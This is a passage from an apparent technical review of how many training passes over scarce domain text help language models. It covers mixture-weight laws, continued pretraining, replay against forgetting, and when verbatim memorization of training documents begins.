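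General text does not fully replace domain text. At 600 million parameters, training on 500 million tokens of Arabic alone gave about the same validation loss as the best mixture with 200 million Arabic tokens. Mixing also takes far more compute. The largest model's mixed run was 97 billion tokens long, whereas the same model on Arabic alone stopped improving after 1.4 billion.

### A law for choosing the weight

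Sedova and colleagues turned their results into a formula that recommends a mixture weight. It starts from the 2023 formula for effective data and applies it only to the scarce corpus:

domain data = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/R*)))

U (unique tokens) and R* (how slowly repeats lose value) are as before, and r − 1 is the number of repeats. Domain data therefore levels off after many passes, whereas general text counts in full:

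effective data = (1 − h) × D + τ × domain data

D is the total number of training tokens and h the mixture weight. The constant τ is the value of a new domain token relative to a general token, for the purpose of predicting the domain. The loss on the domain is then

L = E + A/(effective data)^α + γ × h

The last term is a penalty that grows with the weight of the scarce corpus. To choose h, the developer fits the constants to small runs, enters U and D, and tries values between 0 and 1 to find the one with the lowest predicted loss. That value then determines the number of passes.

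Without the penalty, the answer would be simple. A domain token on pass r adds τ × e^(−(r − 1)/R*) to the effective data, and the general token it displaces would have added 1. More passes therefore help until a repeated domain token is worth no more than a new general one, which happens at

r = 1 + R* × ln τ

If τ were 5 and R* were 10, for example, that would be 17 passes, regardless of corpus size or run length. The penalty lowers this number, especially for a larger corpus. A larger corpus already supplies more effective data, so adding more reduces the loss by less, while the penalty for each point of weight stays the same.

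Like the 2023 formula, this law can't predict the upturn in loss during a run at a fixed weight. A developer can use it to help choose a weight for a planned run, but not to decide when to stop.

Sedova and colleagues fitted the law to the first half of each run and tested it on the second half. On a measure that gives most weight to heavily repeated runs, the law explained 95% of the variation in loss for German, 88% for mathematics and 71% for the quality-filtered web text described below. A version that counts repeated tokens as new explained 78%, 78% and 14%, respectively.

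Good loss predictions don't guarantee good recommendations. A recommended weight wastes training tokens if a run with the best weight would have reached the same loss sooner. The median recommendation wasted 26% of the training tokens and the mean waste was 34%, but one in ten recommendations wasted 76% or more. Ignoring repetition was much worse, with a median waste of 88%.

Developers would most like to fit the law on small models and apply it to a large one, so a second version adds terms for model size. When Sedova and colleagues applied it to a larger model than any used in the fit, the median waste was 24% for mathematics and 58% for German. For French and Swahili it was at least 94%, because most recommendations fell outside the weights they had tested and were counted as a total loss. The form of the equation may be part of the problem, because it makes the data term larger for bigger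 models but leaves the penalty unchanged. For a given run length, the recommended number of passes therefore rises as the model grows, whereas the best number in the experiments fell.

### The best text many times, or more text of lower quality

Developers sometimes determine the size of the corpus by choosing how strictly to filter for quality. A stricter filter leaves less text, so training repeats it more often. Sedova and colleagues tested this tradeoff with models of about 100 million parameters, using an automatic quality score for web pages. They compared the top 1% of their sample (26 million tokens) with wider bands of lower-scoring pages, and measured loss on the text used to train the quality scorer.

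After 30 billion training tokens, the band from the 90th to the 99th percentile reached a loss of 2.33 and the top 1% reached 2.80, each at its best weight. The band from the 95th to the 99th percentile had the lowest loss until about 5 billion tokens, when the 90th-to-99th band overtook it. With five times as much text in every band, the switch came at about 14 billion tokens, and with ten times as much it didn't happen within 30 billion. With all the bands cut to about the same size, so that repetition was equal, the top 1% had the lowest loss throughout. The top 1% was therefore better per token, and it had a higher loss in the first comparison only because there was too little of it.

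Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, reached a similar conclusion with larger models. They sorted web text into six quality bands and defined the information a model gains from training as

information = sum over bands of f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λ × R/log K))

Here M is the number of unique tokens used from a band, R the number of passes over it, and K the total number of training tokens. The constant f is the value of a token in that band, and in the fit a token is worth about 40% as much as one in the band above. λ grows with the size of the model, so a larger model exhausts a band in fewer passes. The loss is a power of the total information.

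They fitted this to 27 runs with models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. On new mixtures and on models of up to 7 billion parameters, the predictions were off by 0.15% on average and 0.96% at most. These are small errors, but the differences between mixtures are small too. Across 25 new mixtures for the model with 1.2 billion parameters, predicted and measured loss had a correlation of 0.76, so the law ranks mixtures usefully but not perfectly. ("Loss" here is a score derived from five question-answering benchmarks.)

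Liu and colleagues list the mixtures that their law considers best when the top 5% of the source text holds 25 billion tokens. Their weights imply these pass counts:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Weight of the top 5% | Passes over it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 billion | 300 billion | 76% | 9 |
| 1.2 billion | 1,000 billion | 50% | 20 |
| 7 billion | 300 billion | 55% | 7 |
| 7 billion | 1,000 billion | 40% | 16 |

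In a longer run, the best text gets a smaller share of the mixture but more passes, as with the German corpora. These are predictions, but the one recommended mixture that was trained, for a model with 2.5 billion parameters, beat the preset mixtures it was compared with.

### Which domains can take more passes

All the pass counts so far depend on the type of text. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), Li, Gu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and ByteDance compared code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text. They mixed one domain at a time with web text that didn't repeat, and tried 1 to 7 passes over the domain text. The unique domain text equalled 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the run's total tokens. Every model had the same number of training tokens per parameter, somewhere above 100.

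Mathematics did best with 5 to 6 passes, code with 4 to 5, and Wikipedia and medical text with 3 to 4. To see what drives the best count, they fitted a curve to each group of runs, took its minimum, and correlated the minimum with three possible causes:

| Possible cause | Correlation with the best number of passes |
| --- | --- |
| Lowest validation loss reached on the domain | −0.944 |
| Model size | 0.400 |
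| Unique domain text as a fraction of the run | 0.018 |

The first correlation suggests that easily predicted domains can take more passes, but it comes from only four domains, and low loss itself doesn't seem to be the cause. When Li and colleagues gave a model more unique mathematics, its loss fell but the best number of passes didn't change. They offer a theoretical explanation based on noise. In a simplified regression model, each pass fits more of both the real pattern and the random error in the examples, so extra passes become harmful later when there is less error. Low loss could then be a sign of regular text with little noise.

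Another study contradicts the rule. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) trained models on mixtures that were 80% scarce text, drawn from corpora of 100 million tokens each. A corpus of formal mathematics and code had a loss of about 0.8, compared with 2.9 for Wikipedia. A model with 50 million parameters did best with 16 passes over the mathematics and code, but 32 over Wikipedia. Half of the Wikipedia corpus contained deliberately added redundancy, which may have affected the comparison. Even so, a developer shouldn't infer a pass count from a domain's loss without a test run.

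The domain also affects whether repeated text can replace new text. Li and colleagues kept a domain's weight in the mixture fixed and replaced unique text with repeats. Four passes over a quarter of the mathematics were nearly as good as one pass over all of it, in line with the 2023 advice, but for Wikipedia the loss rose sharply beyond two passes. Loss on news and scientific papers hardly changed when the mathematics was repeated up to four times, which suggests that a few passes are far too few to cause the damage Hernandez and colleagues saw.

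The number of passes a model can make before its loss rises also depends on the learning rate schedule. Li et al. found that the loss rose after fewer passes when they began lowering the rate earlier in the run, and that a constant rate allowed the most passes. Sedova et al. and Jeha et al. both used a constant rate, so their counts of 20 to 50 passes are probably too high for a developer who lowers the rate before release.

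### Whether a larger model should get fewer passes

The positive correlation with model size seems to conflict with everything in the previous section, where larger models needed fewer passes. The studies differ in what they hold constant as the model grows:

| Study and scarce text | Held constant | Parameters | Best number of passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and Kanamori, Wikipedia | Corpus and weight | 35, 50 and 80 million | 48, 32 and 24 |
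| Wang and Kanamori, medical papers | Corpus and weight | 200 and 520 million | 11 and 8 |
| Sedova and colleagues, German | Corpus and tokens per parameter | 101 and 539 million | 19 and 20 |
| Jeha and colleagues, Arabic | Corpus and tokens per parameter | 380 million, 600 million and 1.43 billion | 20, 20 and 50 |

In Wang and Kanamori's experiments, models of every size train on the same amount of text for a given number of passes. A larger model therefore has more capacity to memorize the same documents, but no additional general text to counteract this. When tokens per parameter are held constant instead, a model five times as large trains on five times as many tokens, and most of the extra text is new general text. This roughly cancels the larger model's greater tendency to overfit, or more than cancels it.

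Li and colleagues produced both results themselves. When they gave every model the same number of training tokens, the best number of passes fell as the models grew. When they kept tokens per parameter constant, it rose slightly. In their design the scarce corpus also grew with the model, which could have contributed to the rise. The German and Arabic corpora stayed the same size, though, and the best count didn't fall there either. (The German runs for the largest model in the table stopped near 20 passes, so its true best count may be higher.)

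A developer who tunes on a small model first should therefore give the small run the same number of tokens per parameter as the large one. Otherwise, the large model's loss can be much higher than it needs to be. Wang and Kanamori took the best pass counts for a model with 80 million parameters and used them for one with 520 million, without lengthening the run. The loss was 0.85 higher for medical papers and 2.49 higher for court decisions than with the best count they tested.

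### Whether corpus size matters

The evidence on corpus size is harder to reconcile. Sedova and colleagues found that, for a run of a given length, smaller corpora do best with more passes. Li and colleagues found that corpus size has almost no effect. The regression theory of Yan and colleagues implies that larger corpora can be repeated more times.

The theory describes training without general text, where another pass is worthwhile as long as it helps at all, but in a mixture of fixed length, it has to help more than the general text it replaces. A few passes could therefore be best for a large corpus, even if many more would each bring small gains.

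Sedova and colleagues describe a corpus by its number of tokens, and Li and colleagues by its fraction of the run. This difference doesn't explain the disagreement between their experiments, because for a given model and run length, doubling the corpus also doubles its fraction.

The results more likely differ because the studies tested different ranges of corpus size relative to the run. Li and colleagues' smallest corpora were 2.5% of the run, while the German corpus of 50 million tokens was about 0.5% of the run for the smallest model and 0.1% for the model with 539 million parameters. In runs with two scarce domains, Sedova and colleagues found that the best number of passes was about 30 when the scarce text was 0.4% of the run and below 7 when it was 10%. The second figure is close to the 3 to 6 passes that Li and colleagues found. Perhaps the best number is high when the corpus is a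 very small fraction of the run and levels off at a few passes once that fraction exceeds about 2%. Part of the decline is arithmetic, since a corpus that is 10% of the run can't get more than ten passes.

This would explain the different levels, but not why the best number of passes stayed flat as the fraction rose from 2.5% to 10%. The groups also used different optimizers and different text, and Li and colleagues never went beyond 7 passes. Their runs also don't show whether absolute size matters when the fraction stays the same, because their corpora grew only when the model and the run grew too.

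## How many passes help when training starts from an already trained model?

Most developers with a specialist corpus take a finished model and train it further. The best pass counts that researchers report for this setting range from about 5 to 64, and the size of the corpus explains little of that range. The training settings seem to matter more, especially how much general text the developer mixes in and how many updates the model gets during one pass. (An update is one adjustment of the parameters, which happens after each batch of text.)

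### Best counts from 5 to 64

Researchers at DatologyAI (2026) found the lowest count. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on web text, then trained it only on one specialist corpus of about 300 million tokens. They did this separately for chemistry, mathematical proofs and music written in letters, and each time validation loss began to rise after about 5 passes.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* that many more passes can help. They continued training a finished model on 100 million tokens of mathematics problems with worked solutions. Every run was 5 billion tokens long, and general text made up the rest. Accuracy on mathematics tests kept rising from 1 pass to 30. In a longer experiment with up to 180 passes, accuracy peaked near 50 passes and then fell sharply as validation loss rose.

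As the number of passes rose from 1 to 30, the weight of the mathematics also rose from 2% to 60%. The comparison therefore shows that repeated mathematics helped the test scores more than the general text it displaced, but not how repeated mathematics compares with new mathematics.

Wang and colleagues also looked at which tokens the later passes damage. They used the original model to pick out the half of the validation tokens that it predicted most confidently and the quarter that it predicted least confidently. Loss on the confident half soon fell close to zero and stayed there. Loss on the least confident quarter fell, reached a minimum and then rose markedly. In a worked solution, these less predictable tokens are often the ones that decide which way the argument goes, so average loss can understate the harm. (The group used this finding to design a training method that hides some of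 the easy tokens.)

In another of their experiments, with only 20 million tokens of mathematics and 40% general text, validation loss was lowest after 25 passes.

Kotha and Liang report the highest number of passes. They pretrained a model with 150 million parameters on almost 4 billion tokens of web text, and then trained it on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions alone. In all three domains, the model could train for 64 passes before overfitting. The limit was 32 passes when the domain text came at the end of the pretraining run, without a restart of the learning rate schedule.

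In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) trained small pretrained models for 12,000 updates on 300,000 to 30 million domain tokens. Validation loss always began to rise before training ended. They don't give pass counts, but for their two smallest models, 12,000 updates cover 30 million tokens about 13 times, which implies an upper limit of about 13 useful passes for those models at that corpus size.

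| Study | Parameters | Unique tokens | General text | Learning rate | Updates per pass | Best number of passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DatologyAI | 1 billion | 300 million | none | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 290 | 5 |
| Bethune and colleagues | 41 and 109 million | 30 million | 0 to 5% | 3×10^-5 | 920 | under 13 |
| Wang and colleagues | 600 million | 20 million | 40% | 10^-5 | 16 | 25 |
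| Wang and colleagues | probably 600 million | 100 million | not stated | 10^-5 | 48 or more | 50 |
| Kotha and Liang | 150 million | 4 million | none | tuned | 1 | 64 |

The count of 50 passes is based on accuracy on mathematics tests, and the other counts are based on validation loss on the domain. The number of updates per pass follows from the batch size in each paper.

### Why the counts differ so much

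In Kotha and Liang's runs, a batch held about 4 million tokens, so one pass over the corpus produced a single update, and 64 passes produced only 64. DatologyAI's model got about 290 updates per pass, and more than 1,400 in total before its loss began to rise. A model that gets one update per pass may need dozens of passes just to learn the general patterns of the domain. This may also be why Yang and colleagues' smallest corpora did best with the most passes.

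The 50 passes over mathematics need another explanation, because they amount to at least 2,400 updates. The learning rate was at the bottom of the range that DatologyAI tried, and a lower learning rate slows both learning and overfitting. General text probably helped as well. Mathematics may also tolerate more repetition than most domains, as Li and colleagues found in pretraining.

The ratio of corpus size to model size can't be the main cause of the difference. DatologyAI's corpora had 0.3 unique tokens per parameter, and Kotha and Liang's had about 0.03. By the penalty law, Kotha and Liang's model should have overfitted sooner because it had less text per parameter, but it tolerated about 13 times as many passes.

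None of these groups varied the batch size on its own, so the role of updates is only inferred by comparing different studies. That is still a good reason not to copy a pass count without the batch size and learning rate used with it. A developer who trains on domain text alone, with hundreds of updates per pass, should expect a limit closer to 5 passes than to 64.

### Spreading the same text through pretraining

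The DatologyAI researchers tested whether saving domain text for the end of training makes good use of it. They pretrained a standard model on 200 billion tokens of general text, then trained it on domain text alone. For comparison, they trained other models with domain text also mixed into pretraining from the start, at a weight of 0.1%, 1%, 2% or 5%, followed by the same domain-only stage. For 300 million domain tokens, a weight of 2% means 13 passes during pretraining, and 5% means 33. In both cases they stopped the final stage at the lowest validation loss, so the standard model could train for as many passes as kept improving it.

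| Domain | Reduction in final domain loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

A saving of 1.75 times means the standard model needed 1.75 times as many pretraining tokens to reach the same final loss. For proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model with early exposure did better than a standard model three times its size. The reductions in loss look small, but test scores also improved, by up to 6 percentage points on mathematics questions and 4 on music theory.

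Early exposure seems to help mainly by limiting overfitting in the final stage. At the same training loss in that stage, the model that had already gone through the music 33 times had a lower validation loss than the model training on it for the first time. It also forgot less general knowledge, probably because it started the final stage closer to its target and needed less adjustment.

The benefit was largest where pretraining had covered the domain least. To test this directly, the researchers trained small models to translate from English to Japanese and changed only the share of ordinary Japanese text in pretraining. When they cut it from 10% to 0.1%, the gain from early exposure to translations rose from about 2% to about 5%. This is better evidence than the comparison of music, proofs and chemistry, which differ in many ways besides their distance from web text.

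During pretraining, the model could make far more than 5 passes over the music corpus before validation loss on it rose. When the corpus made up 10% of the training mixture, this loss began to rise after 50 to 70 billion training tokens, or 17 to 23 passes. The 5% mixture then had the lowest loss until about 240 billion tokens, or 40 passes, when the 2% mixture overtook it. The general text in the mixture partly explains the higher number of passes, but the stage of training also differs. A model that is still learning to predict ordinary text changes in many more ways between passes than a finished model does.

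Few developers can afford to pretrain a model for one corpus. The researchers estimate that pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model with domain text costs more than adapting an existing 3-billion-parameter model, and that the smaller model's lower running costs make up the difference only after about 1 trillion tokens of use.

### Smaller corpora do better with a late start

The advice to start early doesn't hold for every corpus. The DatologyAI researchers cut the music corpus to 30 million and 3 million tokens and repeated the experiment. After 40 billion tokens of pretraining, early exposure improved the final loss by at least 0.5% for all three sizes, and the 30-million-token corpus gained the most. From 120 billion tokens on, the gain kept growing for the 300-million-token corpus but shrank for the two smaller ones. In some cases, the final model was worse with early exposure than one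 trained on the music only at the end.

The arithmetic explains why. Even at a weight of 0.1%, a run of 200 billion tokens contains 200 million tokens of music:

| Unique tokens | Passes at 0.1% | Passes at 1% | Passes at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 million | 0.7 | 7 | 33 |
| 30 million | 7 | 67 | 333 |
| 3 million | 67 | 667 | 3,333 |

For the small corpora, the researchers tried adding the music later in training. They took a model that had trained on 180 billion tokens of general text and trained it on another 20 billion tokens, 1% of them music, before the usual domain-only stage. The music again totaled 200 million tokens, or about 7 passes over the 30-million-token corpus and 67 over the 3-million-token one. The 7 passes helped, but the 67 still caused severe overfitting.

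With the 30-million-token corpus, a weight of 0.1% from the beginning also gives about 7 passes. The late start did better than this and every other weight used from the beginning, so the same number of passes helped more in the last tenth of pretraining than spread over the whole of it. The later text probably had more influence on the final model because less general text followed it.

Two differences may explain why training on 3 million tokens failed for DatologyAI's model, while Kotha and Liang's model tolerated 64 passes over a corpus of similar size. DatologyAI's model had nearly seven times as many parameters. It also went through many more updates, because music made up only 1% of each batch. Its 67 passes over the music took almost 4,800 updates, compared with 64 updates for Kotha and Liang's model.

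### A law that includes the rise in loss

The 2023 formula can't predict that loss will rise, and neither can the mixture law of Sedova and colleagues during a run at a fixed weight. The DatologyAI researchers dealt with this by modelling two quantities separately. Training loss falls throughout the run, and the gap between training loss and validation loss widens throughout. Their law adds the two:

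validation loss = A × T^(−a) + C + G × T^g

T is the total number of tokens in the run, including general text. The first two terms describe the training loss on the domain, and the last term is the gap. All the exponents and constants except A depend on the mixture weight h. Each exponent is a weighted average of a value for domain text and a value for general text, so a larger weight makes the gap grow faster. The other two follow curves that the researchers chose to match their runs:

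C = k₀ − k₁ × log(h + k₂) − k₃ × h

G = c₁ × h^c₂ × e^(c₃ × h)

Validation loss is lowest when the training loss falls exactly as fast as the gap widens. Setting the slope of the law to zero puts this point at

T = (a × A / (g × G))^(1/(a + g))

The exponent g stayed below 1 for weights up to 10%, so doubling the length of the run less than doubles the gap. This is why repeated text could remain useful for so long in the mixtures.

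The law covers only the pretraining stage. To predict the loss after the final domain-only stage, the researchers fitted another power law to the improvement from that stage. This improvement also depends on the length of pretraining.

They tested the laws with two forecasts for the music corpus. Using only runs with weights up to 5%, they predicted the whole loss curve for a weight of 10%, including the rise in loss that begins at about 70 billion tokens. Using runs of up to 120 billion tokens, they predicted that the 2% mixture would overtake the 5% mixture at about 280 billion tokens, once both models had completed the final stage. Longer runs confirmed both forecasts. At 280 billion tokens, the 2% mixture has made 19 passes over the corpus and the 5% mixture has made 47.

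These are harder tests than fitting old data, since a simple extrapolation of a falling curve would have missed both events. But the pretraining law has 12 constants, so a developer needs several pilot runs to fit it. It also has no term for the number of unique tokens, so a fit for 300 million tokens can't predict the best weight for 30 million, although the experiments show that corpus size can change the answer completely.

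### Replay can improve the domain as well

For a developer who can't change the pretraining, replay is the obvious way to add general text. Replay is usually used to prevent forgetting, but Kotha and Liang found that it also lowers loss on the new domain. They took the domain-only recipe with its best number of passes and added general web text, so that this text made up between a quarter and seven eighths of the final stage's updates. They lengthened the final stage to fit the added text and shortened pretraining by the same amount. They estimated that, to match the loss reached with the best share of replay, the recipe without replay would need 1.87 times as much domain text for instructions, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code.

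They suggest two reasons why replay helps. Training loss jumps during the first few updates on a new domain, and replay makes the change of text less abrupt. Replay also limits overfitting, which they illustrate with a regression that has 400 unknowns. The regression first learns from plenty of "pretraining" examples, then adapts to a slightly different target using a few noisy ones. With fewer than 400 new examples, it fits their noise, and mixing in old examples reduces the error. Stronger weight decay, another common remedy for overfitting, had only a small and inconsistent effect in their language models.

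The state of the starting model mattered even more. Compared with the standard recipe, introducing the domain text at the end of pretraining, before the learning rate had fallen, was equivalent to having 2.8 times as much text for instructions, 6.4 times for mathematics and 9.9 times for code. The learning rate has usually already fallen by the time a model is released, so Kotha and Liang ask developers to publish an earlier version too.

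DatologyAI's researchers, by contrast, conclude that replay is no substitute for early exposure. They mixed 10% or 20% general text into the final stage of music training. Replay at 10% helped the standard model, but that model still had a higher loss than the model with early exposure and no replay.

The two studies agree more than this suggests. Kotha and Liang also tried moving part of the domain text to the start of pretraining. Replay alone achieved 67% of the best schedule's gain for mathematics and 46% for instructions (on a logarithmic scale), so early exposure helped in their experiments too. DatologyAI never went above 20% replay, while Kotha and Liang started at 25%, and a higher share might have closed more of the gap.

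Kotha and Liang's results conflict with DatologyAI's on unfamiliar domains. Code was the domain furthest from Kotha and Liang's web text, which contained almost none, and early exposure to code helped no more than replay did. In DatologyAI's experiments, unfamiliar domains gained the most from early exposure. The difference in corpus size, 4 million tokens versus 300 million, could explain this conflict, since DatologyAI's smallest corpora did badly when introduced early. But it doesn't explain why mathematics and instructions benefited, since their corpora were as small as the code corpus.

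### Accuracy can fall while loss improves

Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Domain Continual pretraining by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, found that a model can become worse at answering domain questions early in continued pretraining, even as it gets better at predicting domain text. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B on 50 billion tokens of medical web pages. Its average accuracy on four medical tests fell over the first 5 billion tokens, then rose above its starting level. Its perplexity on encyclopedia articles about medicine fell steadily throughout. Accuracy on common-sense questions also dipped and recovered, and the same pattern appeared in legal text.

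Researchers call this dip and recovery the stability gap, a term from work on image recognition. Guo and colleagues explain it as an imbalance between two pressures on the parameters, one toward learning the new text and one toward keeping general abilities such as following instructions. At first the pressure to learn is stronger. As general abilities decline, the pressure to restore them grows, because predicting medical text also requires them. The evidence for this mechanism is indirect, mainly the dip in common-sense accuracy and larger early changes in the lower layers of the network than in the upper ones.

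Their remedy is to repeat a good subset of the data instead of making one pass over all of it. They selected the 5 billion tokens most similar to medical encyclopedia articles and added general text in roughly the proportions of the original pretraining. Accuracy was highest after the fourth pass.

| Training of OpenLLaMA-3B | Tokens read | Average accuracy on medical tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond pretraining | – | 36.2% |
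| One pass over the medical pages | 50 billion | 37.4% |
| The same pages with general text mixed in | 50 billion | 39.5% |
| Four passes over the selected mixture | 20 billion | 40.7% |

The last row combines repetition, better selection and general text, so repetition accounts for only part of the gain. The learning rate may also have contributed. The paper gives a rate of 3×10^-4 for its basic set-up and 3×10^-5 for the new recipe on this model, and reports that the higher rate harms a model of this size. If the one-pass run used the higher rate, it was at a disadvantage in the comparison.

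The size of the subset mattered too. With 1 billion tokens, the model improved quickly but overfitted in later passes. With 10 billion, it recovered more slowly from the initial dip.

When Guo and colleagues applied the recipe to Llama-3-8B, medical perplexity fell, but medical accuracy also fell slightly. The benefit appeared only after they trained the model on practice questions for the tests. The model then averaged 76.7%, compared with 70.8% for a model first trained for one pass over all 50 billion tokens. Most of that difference comes from one test, where the two models scored 81.4% and 61.8%.

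Developers may therefore stop too soon if they check question accuracy early in the first pass, or miss real damage if they check only loss. Tracking both until accuracy has had time to recover is safer.

### How much general text prevents forgetting

Bethune and colleagues measured forgetting as the rise in loss on general web text. They pretrained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then trained them further on 12 domains, with general text making up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the mixture. They evaluated each model at its lowest domain validation loss, where a sensible developer would stop training. In these runs, a mixture with 1% general text was enough to prevent most of the forgetting, and it barely raised domain loss.

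They summarize the results in a formula:

rise in general loss = A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

D is the number of unique domain tokens, N the number of parameters and p the share of general text. A larger corpus causes more forgetting because the model trains for longer before its domain loss reaches the minimum. General text has the same effect in the formula as extra parameters. For scientific papers B is 544, so a share of 1% protects the model as much as making it 6.4 times larger. With the published constants for that domain and a corpus of 30 million tokens, the formula gives:

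| Parameters | No general text | 1% general text | 5% general text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 41 million | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 1.27 billion | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

About 0.06 of each figure is the constant E, which remains even when p is high. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which is higher at this stage than at the end of pretraining and undoes some of the final improvement.

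The amounts of general text are tiny. In one run with a 1% share, the model had trained on only about 600,000 general tokens when its domain loss was lowest. But when the experimenters limited the supply of general text in a long run, that text repeated many times and protected the model less.

With so little general text, domain loss hardly changed in most runs. It did improve in some of the runs with the least domain text, such as 900,000 tokens of company emails, especially for small models. This fits with Kotha and Liang's larger gains, which came from replay shares of 25% or more. A few percent of general text may be enough to prevent forgetting, but learning as much as possible from a small corpus can take much more.

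### Two languages with little text

Developers who adapt a model to a language with several billion tokens of text often make only one pass over it. Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026), in *EstLLM*, adapted Llama 3.1 8B to Estonian with 8.6 billion tokens from the Estonian National Corpus. In preliminary runs, repeating the Estonian text improved results on Estonian tests only marginally and took much more computation, so they made one pass. *Towards Open Foundation Language Model and Corpus for Macedonian* (2025) also describes a single pass, starting from the instruction-trained version of the same Llama model.

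For the main Estonian model, Dorkin and colleagues mixed the corpus with 27 billion tokens of English, code, mathematics and instructions, giving Estonian a weight of 24%. They also trained a version on Estonian alone. Translation scores below are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

| Model | Estonian tests | English tests | English to Estonian | Estonian to English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
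| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0 | 76.9 | 13.5 | 33.7 |
| Trained on Estonian alone | 64.1 | 67.0 | 34.3 | 18.1 |
| Trained on the mixture | 69.5 | 75.4 | 28.1 | 36.8 |

One pass over Estonian alone caused serious forgetting. English scores fell by 10 points, and translation into English became much worse. The mixture prevented nearly all of this and produced better scores on the Estonian tests. Some of that advantage may come from the instruction data, which resembles test questions, or from training on four times as many tokens.

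Basque is closer to a case where data is truly scarce. Kotha and Liang's Basque runs used 40 million or 200 million tokens and a learning rate of 10^-5. Replay raised accuracy on common-sense questions by up to 2%. With more Basque text, replay lowered validation loss by less, but the gain in accuracy remained.

The Estonian mixture was 76% other text, far more than the 1% that protected the small models of Bethune and colleagues. Those models trained on at most 30 million domain tokens, and forgetting grows with the size of the domain corpus. Bethune and colleagues could also replay text from the model's pretraining corpus, whereas Dorkin and colleagues had to guess what Llama's pretraining corpus contained. Dorkin and colleagues compared only 76% with none, so a much smaller share might have protected the model's English just as well.

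## When does memorization begin, and does it end useful learning?

The pass counts so far are based on validation loss and test scores, which don't measure whether the model can reproduce its training documents verbatim. This matters for small specialist corpora because they are often private or under copyright.

### Three events at different passes

Repetition brings three changes that are easy to confuse. The gap between training loss and validation loss widens. Some training passages become extractable, meaning that the model has memorized them verbatim. And validation loss stops falling and turns upward. Suppose a developer trains a model on 9,500 discharge letters, with these imaginary results:

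| Pass | Training loss | Validation loss | Gap | Letters with an extractable passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.92 | 0.02 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 0.08 | 0% |
| 4 | 1.35 | 1.64 | 0.29 | 3% |
| 7 | 0.95 | 1.58 | 0.63 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.66 | 1.06 | 20% |

The gap is widening by the second pass, extraction has begun by the fourth, and validation loss rises only after the seventh. A developer who releases the model with the lowest validation loss therefore releases one that can reproduce parts of about 850 letters.

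Memorization can begin at a different time from when useful learning ends because validation loss is an average over unseen letters, whereas extraction depends on single passages and can rise steeply. If the model's top guess is right for 76% of the tokens in its training documents, and its mistakes fall at random, it gets 20 tokens in a row right 0.4% of the time. That rate rises to 19% when the model guesses 92% of tokens correctly, and to 67% when it guesses 98% correctly. These rates are only a rough guide because real mistakes cluster on unpredictable words such as names.

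### How to test for extraction

Slack and Al Moubayed's test follows one that Carlini and colleagues set out in 2022. The model always picks the most probable token, and its output must match the original text exactly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a 50-token opening and a 50-token continuation as the common choice. Slack and Al Moubayed's 20-token continuation is easier to match, so rates from different studies aren't comparable.

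The length of the opening also matters. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained Med-Llama-3-8B, a medical model, to diagnose patients from hospital records. They then gave it the opening of a training record and counted a match if its output contained any 30 consecutive tokens of that record. The match rate was 4.6% with a 50-token opening and 30.5% with a 500-token opening. Before this training, the same model's rates were 0% and 8.8%, so part of the 30.5% must come from stock phrases or from text that the opening makes easy to guess.

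A test for memorization needs a control, because a model can complete some passages without having trained on exact copies of them. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) took 1,000 passages that a 1-billion-parameter model could complete, removed every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model. The new model still completed a significant fraction of them. Many of the passages that the original model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many near-identical versions.

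Exact matching can also miss memorized text, because one wrong token is enough to fail. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) questions how robust this test is, because small numerical differences in hardware and software apparently changed a few tokens in its runs.

A positive result doesn't mean ordinary users will see the passage. If the model gives each of 20 correct tokens a probability of 0.6, the test counts the passage as extractable, but a user whose system samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities would get all 20 right about once in 27,000 attempts.

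### Memorization before the best pass

Slack and Al Moubayed trained eight open models, with 1.4 billion to 70 billion parameters, for up to 8 passes over at most 5,000 examples. Verbatim memorization rose sharply in the first few passes, often well before validation perplexity or task performance reached its best. Without any countermeasure, the models memorized an average of 12% of examples at 2.8 billion parameters and 26% at 70 billion. Choosing the pass with the best task performance gave less memorization than choosing the one with the best validation perplexity.

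Their domain-adaptation runs memorized less than their instruction-tuning runs. The domain texts were mostly short, such as film reviews, question pairs and news articles, with no general text mixed in. Memorization rates may differ for long documents or for domain corpora diluted with general text.

Memorization and useful learning overlapped for several passes when Li, Qian and colleagues trained Med-Llama-3 on 10,000 Yale records. They checked the model after each of 10 passes. Memorization had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass, while validation loss kept falling until the seventh. Diagnostic accuracy on new patients also peaked at the seventh pass, when the model reproduced 30-token stretches from 7.5% of the records. By the tenth pass, that share had grown to 11.6% and accuracy had declined.

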